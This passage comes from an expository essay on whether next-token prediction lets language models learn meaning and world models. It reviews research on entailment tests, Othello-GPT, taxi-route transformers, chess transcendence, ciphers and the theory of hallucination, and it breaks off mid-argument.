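$$x \text{ entails } y \iff p(xy) = p(xx).$$

In other words, after saying *x*, the speaker is exactly as likely to say *y* as to repeat *x*. A toy language with three sentences and three equally common beliefs illustrates this.

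| The speaker believes that John has | Share of speakers | Sentences the speaker may use |
|---|---|---|
| no cats | 1/3 | "John has no cats" |
| one cat | 1/3 | "John has a cat" |
| two cats | 1/3 | "John has a cat", "John has two cats" |

Only speakers who believe John has two cats say "John has two cats", and they choose it half the time. The probability of hearing it twice is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. The probability of "John has two cats" followed by "John has a cat" is also 1/12, so the test correctly finds an entailment. In the other direction, the probability of hearing "John has a cat" twice is 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, but that of "John has a cat" followed by "John has two cats" is only 1/12, because the one-cat speakers contribute only to the first figure. In general, the two probabilities are equal only if every belief that makes *x* true also makes *y* true.

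A language model trained on such texts never learns what a cat is, or what anybody believes. It needs only the probabilities.

Real people do not choose true sentences at random. The second version of the theorem uses speakers who follow the principles of the philosopher Paul Grice, which means that they try to be informative without wasting words. The probability of a text rises with the information it gives the listener and falls with its cost, such as its length. If $ marks the end of a text, the test becomes

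$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}.$$

Each side is the ratio of the chance that the speaker goes on to say *y* to the chance that the speaker stops. On the right, the speaker has just said *y*, so repeating it takes effort and gives the listener no new information. On the left, the speaker has just said *x*. If *x* entails *y*, adding *y* also takes effort and gives no new information, so the two ratios are equal.

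The theorem applies to an ideal model that knows the true probabilities. Merrill and colleagues also estimated how much text would guarantee a good approximation if one simply counted sentences. With their settings, the number for sentences of ℓ words is about

$$n \approx 1280 \times 21^{\,\ell+1}.$$

The 21 comes from a perplexity of about 20 per word, and each extra word multiplies the number of training sentences needed by 21. Sentences of four words need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had. Sentences of ten words need about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as many. These amounts guarantee the result, so less text might be enough in practice. But the derivation starts with the cost of two sentences together and seems to end with the cost of only one. If both were included, four-word sentences would need about 10¹⁶ training sentences.

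A neural network could need less text because it generalises to sentences it has not seen. But the test depends on *p*(*yy*), the probability that somebody says the same thing twice in a row. Such repetition is rare, and training a model to reduce its average surprise puts little weight on estimating the probability of rare texts well. The paper therefore doubted that the test would work on the language models of the time.

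### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried it on models ranging from GPT-2 to the largest Llama 2. They used four collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment, and calculated the score

$$\log p(xy) - \log p(x\$) - \log p(yy) + \log p(y\$),$$

which should be about zero when *x* entails *y* and higher otherwise. The score did separate entailed pairs from the rest better than chance, though far from perfectly. But it pointed the wrong way, since entailed pairs had higher scores than the others. The reversed test generally worked better for models that were better at predicting text. In one model whose training the researchers could follow, performance on three of the collections rose sharply at around a billion tokens.

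The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Grice's principles allow. After "I have two cats", an efficient speaker might add "One is orange" but would not add "I have a cat". But in six collections of real text, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. The researchers estimate that perfectly efficient speakers would produce at most a few such sentences in 100,000. Some of the redundant sentences added emphasis, as when a restaurant reviewer complained about the lemon in a beer and then wrote "Not an orange- a lemon." Others summed up what came before or drew a conclusion from it.

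So the probabilities of real models do carry information about entailment, which is evidence against the strong view that a learner can get nothing about meaning from form. This does not support the 2022 account of how the information gets there. No single rule extracts it, because the original direction worked better for sentences with "and" and "or", and mostly for those with numbers. The study's baseline controlled for length, but the study does not fully exclude the simpler explanation that entailed sentences are likely continuations anyway because they tend to share words and a subject with the sentence before them.

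A more general theorem in the 2022 paper shows that an ideal model's probabilities determine any relation between the meanings of sentences, as long as each difference in that relation changes the probability of some text. The proof gives no method for finding the relation, and it does not establish what the words refer to. On a mirror-image Earth, where people use "left" for the side called "right" here, libraries would contain the same sentences as ours, including that most people write with their right hand and that the heart lies slightly to the left. A reader who had never seen a human body could not tell from either library which side was which, so Bender and Koller's conclusion holds for this kind of reference.

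### Meaning as relations among words

Some philosophers and psychologists reject the premise that meaning has to be a link to something outside language. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, or how the concept relates to other concepts. "Unicorn" has a meaning although unicorns don't exist. A person who knows that a bishop in chess moves diagonally, and how the other pieces move, understands "bishop" without having seen a chess set. On this view, language models could learn a good part of meaning from text, because text contains many such relations.

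Bender and Koller would reply that relations among words, however rich, leave out the main function of language, which is to convey intents. They cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who observed that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, since each definition leads only to more Chinese words. This is a strong objection to the view that meaning consists entirely of relations among words, but a weaker one to the view that those relations are part of meaning, because a reader who already knew a few of the words could start working out the others. Researchers can measure how much knowing those few words would help.

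### Matching words with pictures

Networks trained on photographs represent pictures as vectors, as language models do with words. If the two kinds of network arrange the same things in similar ways, it may be possible to match words with pictures by their arrangement alone. Suppose a text model gives a similarity of 0.8 for "cat" and "dog", 0.3 for "dog" and "truck", and 0.1 for "cat" and "truck". An image model has sorted photographs into three unlabelled piles, P, Q and R, with similarities of 0.7 for Q and R, 0.4 for P and R, and 0.2 for P and Q. Q and R are the closest pair, so they should be the cats and the dogs, and P should be the trucks. "Truck" is closer to "dog" than to "cat", and P is closer to R than to Q, so R should be the dogs and Q the cats.

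With more categories, a computer looks for the pairing π that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2,$$

where *A* holds the similarities between words and *B* those between piles. Ten categories allow 10! = 3,628,800 pairings, few enough to try them all. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a survey of such work, report that Schnaus and colleagues matched up to 100 per cent of categories correctly in a ten-category test of this kind. The same group built an image classifier that used no labelled examples. It was right 51.1 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing would give 10 per cent.

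The matching results bear on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments. They imagine a system trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, which then has to answer questions like "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" They call the test ridiculous because the data contain no link between the words and the pictures. The matching results suggest that there is a link, in the pattern of similarities. The link is weak so far, since sorting pictures into ten categories is much easier than counting jumping dogs. Also, if an image network has ever trained on labels or captions, language has already shaped its vectors. Still, unlabelled photographs could even establish which side the word "right" refers to, since most people shown writing would be using their right hand.

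Knowing a few words already helps further. Aho and colleagues, also in the survey, gave a simulated learner some words already matched to images, then showed it two new words and two new images. It paired them correctly about 80 per cent of the time when it knew 21 concepts and about 90 per cent when it knew 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers used the same algorithm, GloVe, to make the word and image vectors, so part of the agreement between them may come from the algorithm.

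Other results in the survey vary a lot in strength. In one study, people and two AI models, one of them trained on text and images, repeatedly picked the odd one out of three objects. The judgments covered 1,854 objects, and the arrangements derived from the models' answers closely resembled those derived from people's. In another study, the similarities among word vectors correlated only very weakly with those among listeners' brain responses, at about 0.06 to 0.09.

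Some researchers conclude from such findings that the shared arrangement reflects a fundamental level of reality, a view known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Ramidi and Scharp reject this view, arguing that the arrangement could instead come from the algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the human surroundings on Earth that produced all the data. Only the first of these three explanations would undermine the case for learning meaning from text. If human surroundings shape both the sentences and the photographs, for example, there is reason to expect text to contain information about those surroundings.

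### Models trained on images

The premise that the data contain only form is false for a model trained on captioned pictures, because the captions connect "coconut" with pictures of coconuts. The model doesn't need to infer that link from similarities. Bender and Koller allowed for this in 2020, writing that a system could conceivably learn meaning from additional data to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. Bender's 2026 remark about a very thin kind of understanding is consistent with that.

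The link between words and the world that captioned images provide can reasonably be called thin. A photograph of a coconut doesn't show how heavy it is, and no photograph shows what "yesterday" or "unless" means. Captions usually describe what is in the picture, but seldom show what the writer wanted from the reader. Developers can fill some of these gaps in the data with video, sound or records of what people did next, whereas the original claim was that learning meaning from text alone is impossible in principle. That claim still applies to a base model trained only on text, but many of today's chatbots also accept images.

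### What evidence can settle

Experiments can show whether a model's probabilities reflect entailment, how many known words a system needs before it can match the rest to pictures, and whether its answers break down in situations unlike any in its training data. The results so far on the first two questions are evidence that text contains some usable information about meaning, but the mirror-image case shows that it can't contain all of it.

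No experiment can decide whether relations among words count as meaning, and the role of intent is also partly a matter of definition. In 2020 Bender and Koller defined understanding as recovering somebody else's intent, which researchers can test, at least roughly, by checking whether a system does what people wanted. The 2021 passage instead concerns the lack of any intent behind the text a model produces. A system could do well on the 2020 definition without having intents of its own.

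People who side with Piantadosi and people who side with Bender could therefore accept all of these results and still disagree. Both would expect a text-only model to answer correctly that most people write with their right hand, and accept that its training text can't settle which side of the body that is, but they would disagree about whether the model knows what "right" means.

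## What a model must represent to predict well

When a text-only model answers that most people write with their right hand, something inside it must produce that answer, whether or not the model understands the word "right". Many people argue that whatever produces the answer must come to resemble knowledge of the world. People and physical processes produce text, and anything about them that affects the text would help to predict it. The best possible predictor would therefore have to capture all of these influences, however simple its training objective.

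### Predicting a writer and imitating one

Continuing a text can take far more computation than producing it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows this with the example of a page that contains the words "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Writing it may have been easy, since the writer could pick the primes first, multiply them and type the product. A predictor is given the product first, so it can only continue correctly by factoring it.

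In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) generalises from cases like this. An imitator can produce a page of factorisations by choosing any primes and multiplying them, but a predictor has to give a high probability to the primes that actually come next. Similarly, the writer of a news story or a scientific paper's results section reports what happened, while a predictor has to anticipate it. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky concludes that the objective keeps rewarding better abilities even after a model has matched the people who wrote the text.

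That conclusion seems right, but Yudkowsky also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that this compares two tasks without specifying how well either must be done. Being human has no upper limit on performance either, since a cleverer person could always do better at it. One commenter added that Yudkowsky retreated in the discussion to the weaker claim that being human isn't enough to solve the prediction task. The argument needs only that. A more important complaint for this section, from the same thread, is that the title describes what GPTs are, while the text only discusses what their training rewards.

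### What low loss guarantees

By the chain rule, a system with exactly the right next-token probabilities also has the right probabilities for whole documents, so in principle predicting one token at a time loses nothing. Real models' probabilities are only approximately right, and small errors could add up over a long passage. Cao and Vempala prove that, under certain assumptions, minimising the loss limits this accumulation.

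Their proof uses a distinguisher, a small program that tries to tell a model's text from real text. It reads the beginning of a document and the *k* tokens that follow, and either raises a flag or doesn't. It might check grammar, for example, or multiply the claimed prime factors. Its advantage is

$$a = P(\text{flag on the model's } k \text{ tokens}) - P(\text{flag on the real } k \text{ tokens}),$$

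averaged over all positions in real documents. If a grammar checker flags 30 per cent of a trigram model's continuations and 2 per cent of the real ones, its advantage is 0.28.

The main idea is that any distinguisher with an advantage can be used to improve the model. One takes the model's probability *q* for each possible continuation *s* of a beginning *x*, and lowers it if the distinguisher flags that continuation:

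$$q'(s \mid x) = \frac{q(s \mid x)\, e^{-a\,d(x,s)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here *d* is 1 for a flagged continuation and 0 otherwise, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Applying this change to suitably spaced blocks of text lowers the average loss per token by at least *a*²/4*k*. The improved model is only a little larger than the old one, because it adds just the distinguisher and some bookkeeping.

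Suppose that a network has the lowest loss possible for its size, and that the best network of a slightly larger size improves on it by less than ε²/4*k*. Then no small distinguisher can have an advantage above ε, because such a distinguisher would have made a bigger improvement possible. For windows of ten tokens and an ε of 0.1, the threshold is about 0.0004 bits per token. Improvements that large can occur at only a limited number of sizes, because the loss can't keep falling by that much. So if developers pick a starting size at random from a wide enough range, they have at least a 90 per cent chance of picking one where the guarantee holds. They don't need to find a distinguisher or know what it would check.

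This is a strong result, but its assumptions are demanding. It covers recurrent networks, not transformers. It assumes that training finds a network with the lowest possible loss for its size, measured over the whole source of the text, and it doesn't establish how many documents that would take. The network's running time can also grow exponentially with *k*, so the theorem doesn't contradict the factoring example. A small program can check prime factors by multiplying them, so the guarantee applies, but the network that satisfies it may need an impractical amount of computation.

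The guarantee has two further limits that matter for the experiments below. It is an average over beginnings taken from real documents, so it doesn't cover situations that never appear in the training text. It also covers only the model's output text, not how the network produces it.

### Why a good average is not enough

The argument from optimal prediction describes an ideal predictor, but trained models have finite data and size, and rare cases hardly affect their average loss. Suppose 49990139543 is the product of two primes. The smaller one could be any of about 20,000 primes, so a model that has a list of primes but can't factor would have a loss of about 14 bits when predicting it. If a problem like this occurs once in a billion tokens, learning to solve it lowers the average loss by about 14 billionths of a bit per token, which is less than almost anything else the network could learn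 would.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a nearly perfect predictor that contains no information about its world. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal choice. The "model" gives each column a probability of 1/7 every time, whatever the position. If the board has 1,000 rows, no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3 per cent, of the possible positions, so every prediction in those positions is legal.

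The same paper proves that a model that correctly identifies the legal moves in every position has fully recovered the rules. But a model that does so in 99.3 per cent of positions may have recovered none of them, so finding out what a trained network has learned requires examining the network itself.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One therefore has to know the discs' current colours to tell whether a move is legal.

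The network, an eight-layer GPT called Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves such as "F4", without the rules or a picture of the board, so it had to learn even that F4 is next to F5. Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. To check for memorisation, they also trained a version on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the move the model rated most likely was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

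They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read something from a network's internal activations, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear one is itself a small neural network. The table gives each probe's error rate at the layer where it did best.

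| Training games | Illegal predictions (%) | Linear probe error (%) | Nonlinear probe error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 93.29 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 5.17 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Random legal games | 0.01 | 20.4 | 1.7 |

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the internal board. They changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one square, then let the network finish computing. Measured against the legal moves for the edited board, the network's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 such edits, compared with 2.68 for its predictions from before the edit. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. This is good evidence that the network uses its internal board to predict moves, since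 it can't have memorised what to do in positions that never occur.

Later work strengthened the result. The linear probes seem to have performed poorly partly because of how the discs were labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) finds a linear form, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that probe results differ depending on whether the discs are coded by colour or by whose turn it is. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy without supervision.

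### A street map of Manhattan

Othello-GPT did best when trained on random games, which are unusually informative. A 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues shows how much the informativeness of training data matters. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence lists the start, the destination and the turns, such as "N" or "SW". They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks.

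All three models nearly always predicted a legal turn, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest. But the models did badly on a test of whether they recognise when two routes have reached the same place. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination have the same legal continuations. The shortest-path model scored 0.10 on this test, where a perfect map would score 1. It also handled detours badly. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent.

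They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It had flyovers and streets that ran in impossible directions. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real map.

For the random-walk model, that conclusion now looks wrong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a detailed map inside this model. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell with at least 90 per cent accuracy from the activations that the taxi was there. They also changed the position the model represented by subtracting the vector for the taxi's current intersection and adding the vector for another one next to the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn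 was correct for the new position in more than half the trials. Another part of the network tracks the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still makes legal turns, but the taxi rarely reaches distant destinations.

The errors arise because the model's representation of its position on the map becomes inaccurate. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its internal space. When the signal for the current position is weak, another intersection can become more active, and the model may then output a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the current one. This happens mostly late in a ride that is still far from its destination, a situation that is rare in training but common in the tests. The training rides start 9 moves from the destination, compared with a median of 32 in the mapping test. The control in the 2024 study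 spread its errors at random, so it could not reproduce this pattern.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the score on the same-place test rose from 0.52 to 0.69. So the weak signal explains a good part of the failures, but not all of them, since the same-place score reached only 0.69.

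The models trained on shortest routes differ from the others. The last column of the table comes from Beckmann and colleagues, and the other columns come from the 2024 study.

| Training routes | Legal next turns (%) | Same-place test (0 to 1) | Valid routes with 10% random detours (%) | Intersections readable from activations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100 | 0.10 | 8 | 12.7 |
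| Shortest, altered distances | about 100 | 0.05 | 3 | 17.1 |
| Random walks | about 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 99.6 |

The models in all three rows had the same objective and nearly the same accuracy on the next turn, but only the random-walk model learned much of the map. The most likely reason is the training data. Random walks pass through the same places in many ways, and a model needs to keep track of its position to predict them. Shortest routes never show what happens after a wrong turn, so a model can predict them well without the information it would need to recover from one. The random-walk model also had far more text, 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million for the shortest-path model. However, the model trained with altered distances had 1.7 billion tokens and did no better than the shortest-path model.

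The Othello models fit this pattern. The version trained on random games passed the same-place test and kept playing almost perfectly after forced detours, while the version trained on championship games failed immediately.

Network shape and training objective matter too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from making the network deeper and hardly any from making it wider. It also proposes training the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues found that this improved the map of streets. A probe identified the next intersection in 94.8 per cent of cases, up from 81.9 per cent with ordinary next-token prediction. Another option is to predict several tokens at once, but *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that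 this introduces its own systematic failure, "structural hallucination".

Even for toy worlds, it is difficult to predict which data will produce a map. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) notes that this is because the tasks are too complex to show which statistical structure gives rise to what the network learns.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also model patterns in its data well without modeling what produces them. Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets from geometrical patterns long before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer learns only such patterns or also the law behind them. They simulated planets moving around a sun under Newton's laws and trained the transformer to predict the positions. It did this well, even for solar systems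 that were not in its training data.

The researchers then trained the network a little further, on a small set of examples, to output the force on a planet at each point. A network that had learned Newton's laws should need only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found nonsensical laws that changed with the set of solar systems they used.

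The study also introduces a general version of this test, called an inductive bias probe. The researchers train a network on many small made-up tasks in which the right answer depends only on the true state of the world, such as the position on an Othello board. If the network has learned to use that state, it should treat two inputs with the same state alike and inputs with different states differently. Othello networks tended to group positions by their legal next moves instead of by the full board.

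These findings are less at odds with the argument from optimal prediction than they seem. The argument says that a perfect predictor captures whatever affects the text, which leaves out anything that doesn't. Under Newton's laws, a planet of mass *m* at distance *r* from a sun of mass *M* feels a force *F* and has an acceleration *a*:

$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2}, \qquad a = \frac{F}{m} = \frac{GM}{r^2}$$

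A planet's mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. A network can predict orbits very well without representing the planet's mass, which it would need to calculate the force. This shows why good predictions of one kind of data are weak evidence that a model has found the laws behind that data, though it can't explain why the formulas were nonsensical.

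The interventions on Othello-GPT still show that the network uses an internal board for the task it was trained on, even though the inductive bias probe shows that the network doesn't readily use that board for new tasks.

### Planning a rhyme

A model that predicts one word at a time can still work out later words in advance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one example, the model followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the researchers found that the model was already considering words that rhyme with "grab it" at the line break, and then built the sentence towards "rabbit". Anthropic says its researchers had expected the model to write word by word without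 much forethought.

The prediction objective favors this kind of planning because anticipating the rhyme helps a model predict the middle of the line. A poet who has settled on "rabbit" is more likely to put words like "hunger" and "starving" before it. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so we can't tell from this example which stage of training produced the planning.

### Playing better than the players

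If a model learns to predict what people do, it might seem that it can't do better than they did. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its training data. They also proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choices. At temperature *T*, the model picks move *m* with probability

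$$P_T(m) = \frac{P(m)^{1/T}}{\sum_{m'} P(m')^{1/T}}.$$

At *T* = 1 it follows the probabilities it has learned, and as *T* approaches 0 it always picks the likeliest move.

A small example shows why lowering the sampling temperature, *T*, helps. Three players face the same three positions. Each finds the best move in two positions and misses it in a different third one. A model trained on all their games gives the best move a probability of 2/3 in every position. At *T* = 1 it plays about as well as they do. If each position has one alternative move, the best move's probability rises to 80 per cent at *T* = 0.5 and to 99.9 per cent at *T* = 0.1. At *T* = 0.1 the model plays better than any of the three, because they make their errors in different positions and the majority is right in each one.

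Low-temperature sampling can make the model better than the players in its training data, but this is a more limited gain than what Yudkowsky describes. The model combines what the players know and need not find a move that none of them would. If most of them make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the model repeat it almost every time. The gain also depends on the sampling, not on the training objective alone, because a perfect predictor at *T* = 1 would make the players' mistakes as often as they do.

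### What "it only predicts the next word" implies

"Next-token prediction" describes what pretraining rewards, but people often use the phrase as if it described what happens inside the network. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this a confusion of levels. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. The essay also cites Anthropic's study of how Claude predicts line breaks. The network tracks its position in the line with spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates them to compare that position with the expected length of the line.

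The essay also claims that the inside of an AI probably looks like a world model. The shortest-path transformers are a reason for caution, since the same objective gave them a sense of direction but very little of the map. Larger models can be just as uneven. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about who sits where, and it solved every one whose clues fixed all the seats. But it scored only 0.21 on the same-place test, which here checks whether the model treats two sets of clues alike when they allow the same seatings. GPT-4 is now an old model, and Beckmann's work shows that a low score on this test doesn't prove that the internal model is missing. Still, GPT-4's results show that correct answers aren't enough to establish that a model has a coherent picture of the puzzle.

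More careful versions of the optimistic view set a condition on the training data. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that language models discover causal structure much as experimenters do, by comparing contexts to find which differences change what comes next. He holds that this structure matches the world only if the training texts are well chosen. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise suggests that next-token prediction may produce models of actions and their effects if the data is sufficiently diverse. It adds that further training on records of actions and their results can improve these models.

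Othello-GPT was trained to predict strings, and its moves depend on an internal representation of the board, so Bender and colleagues were too quick to say that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world. But a chatbot that predicts text about medicine or tax law well may not have a sound model of either. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network or test it on cases that its training text rarely covers, as they did with the taxi routes.

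## Errors that come from the prediction objective

Researchers can also use the prediction objective to work out where a model is likely to go wrong. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning high probabilities to text that people write, so it may struggle when the right answer is something people rarely write. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted several errors from this reasoning and then found them. (Autoregression here means next-word prediction.) Other researchers have traced two more problems to the same objective: hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible but false statement, and the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one order can't recall it in the other.

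### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy and colleagues compare language models with the human body, which is prone to back pain partly because its basic plan evolved for life on four legs. Language models are likewise trained to predict text but now used for many other tasks, and their errors may still reflect that training.

The main example in "Embers of Autoregression" is rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, so a person who can decode one sentence can decode any other. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site and swapped in odd words to make a less likely set, with sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words in the second set to make a third, very unlikely one. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences correctly, but only 13 per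 cent of the very unlikely ones. In one case it decoded the odd name "Annathon" as "Annabeth".

Bayes' rule, which also underlies the noisy-channel model, helps to explain this:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher text}) \propto P(\text{cipher text} \mid \text{answer})\;P(\text{answer})$$

If a model could decode the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every answer except the right one, so the second factor would make no difference. But suppose the model can decode it only roughly, and assigns the cipher text a probability 20 times higher if the name is "Annathon" than if it is "Annabeth". If "Annabeth" is 100 times more common in ordinary text, the model will still rate it five times more probable than "Annathon". McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model does this calculation internally, only that its errors should look as if it did.

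They found similar gaps in other tasks. All the figures in the table are for GPT-4.

| Task | What varies | Accuracy, likely or common case (%) | Accuracy, unlikely or rare case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Probability of the answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97 | 53 |
| Encoding into rot-13 | Probability of the input | 21 | 11 |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant of Pig Latin is | 42 | 23 |

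Arithmetic can show the same effect. In one example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. Difficulty seeing individual letters doesn't explain the cipher results, because GPT-4 could spell 99.9 per cent of 1,000 test words.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and McCoy and colleagues claimed only that unlikely cases are harder for language models, not that they are impossible. A year later they tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought, intermediate text that it can use as working memory before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1's accuracy on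 the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9 per cent when using second letters. But a gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i". The model also tended to write a longer chain of thought when the right answer was unlikely.

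Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the cipher test on the reasoning models of 2026, so there is no current figure to compare with o1's. *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption problems, found that models including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often got names wrong under two of its ciphers. This would fit the theory, since names are hard to guess from context, but the benchmark classifies errors by type, not by how probable the answer was.

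The closest recent evidence is in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on questions where a common association points to the wrong answer. In one example, a person asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances and walking usually go together, but the car has to get there too. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, the error rates were 3.6 per cent for Gemini, 8.8 for GPT, 16.2 for Claude and 36.4 for DeepSeek. In another test, the models read a description that fitted two scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. They chose the wrong scientist in 2.5 to 37.2 per cent of cases, often even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant fact on its own.

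The questions are designed to mislead models, so the rates are little guide to everyday use. Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem that the more frequent association wins, but it assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates, which is most of what they set out to prove. The experiments are more convincing, and suggest that common associations still override explicit information in some recent models, at rates that vary widely from model to model.

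The prediction objective explains why these errors tend towards likely text, but it doesn't make them unavoidable. A perfect predictor would decode every cipher text correctly if the decodings in its source text were correct. GPT-4 made mistakes because it had learned the cipher imperfectly, and how well a model learns a cipher depends partly on its training data. Rot-13 is about 60 times more common in Internet text than a cipher that moves letters two places, and both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 did much better on it. More practice on rare tasks should therefore help, and o1's results are consistent with that.

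### How true training text can lead to false statements

No amount of practice would help a model answer some questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if every statement in the training text were true. A model could avoid false statements by always answering "I don't know" or by copying out random training documents, but it would then predict new text poorly. Their proof therefore has to show that a model with limited data makes errors because it is trained to match the probabilities of its source.

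We can compare writing with judging by giving a language model a quiz on whether statements are valid. Half of the statements are true and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are picked at random from a set *E* of plausible errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors in the set.

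The model can fail the quiz in two ways, one of which is to accept errors. If it accepts a tenth of the |*E*| possible errors, each of those has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together they make up at least a tenth of what the model writes.

The threshold can also reject true statements. Suppose statements below it make up a tenth of real text. If the model is calibrated, they also make up about a tenth of its own text. True statements can account for little of that tenth, because there are far fewer of them than plausible errors and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Most of that tenth must therefore be errors.

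Each kind of failure concerns half the quiz, which is why the combined result contains a factor of 2:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, err_quiz is the share of quiz questions it gets wrong, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the difference between how often the model gives its own text a probability above the threshold and how often it does so for real text. Training on cross-entropy pushes δ towards zero, because if the model's text were above the threshold too often, scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower the loss.

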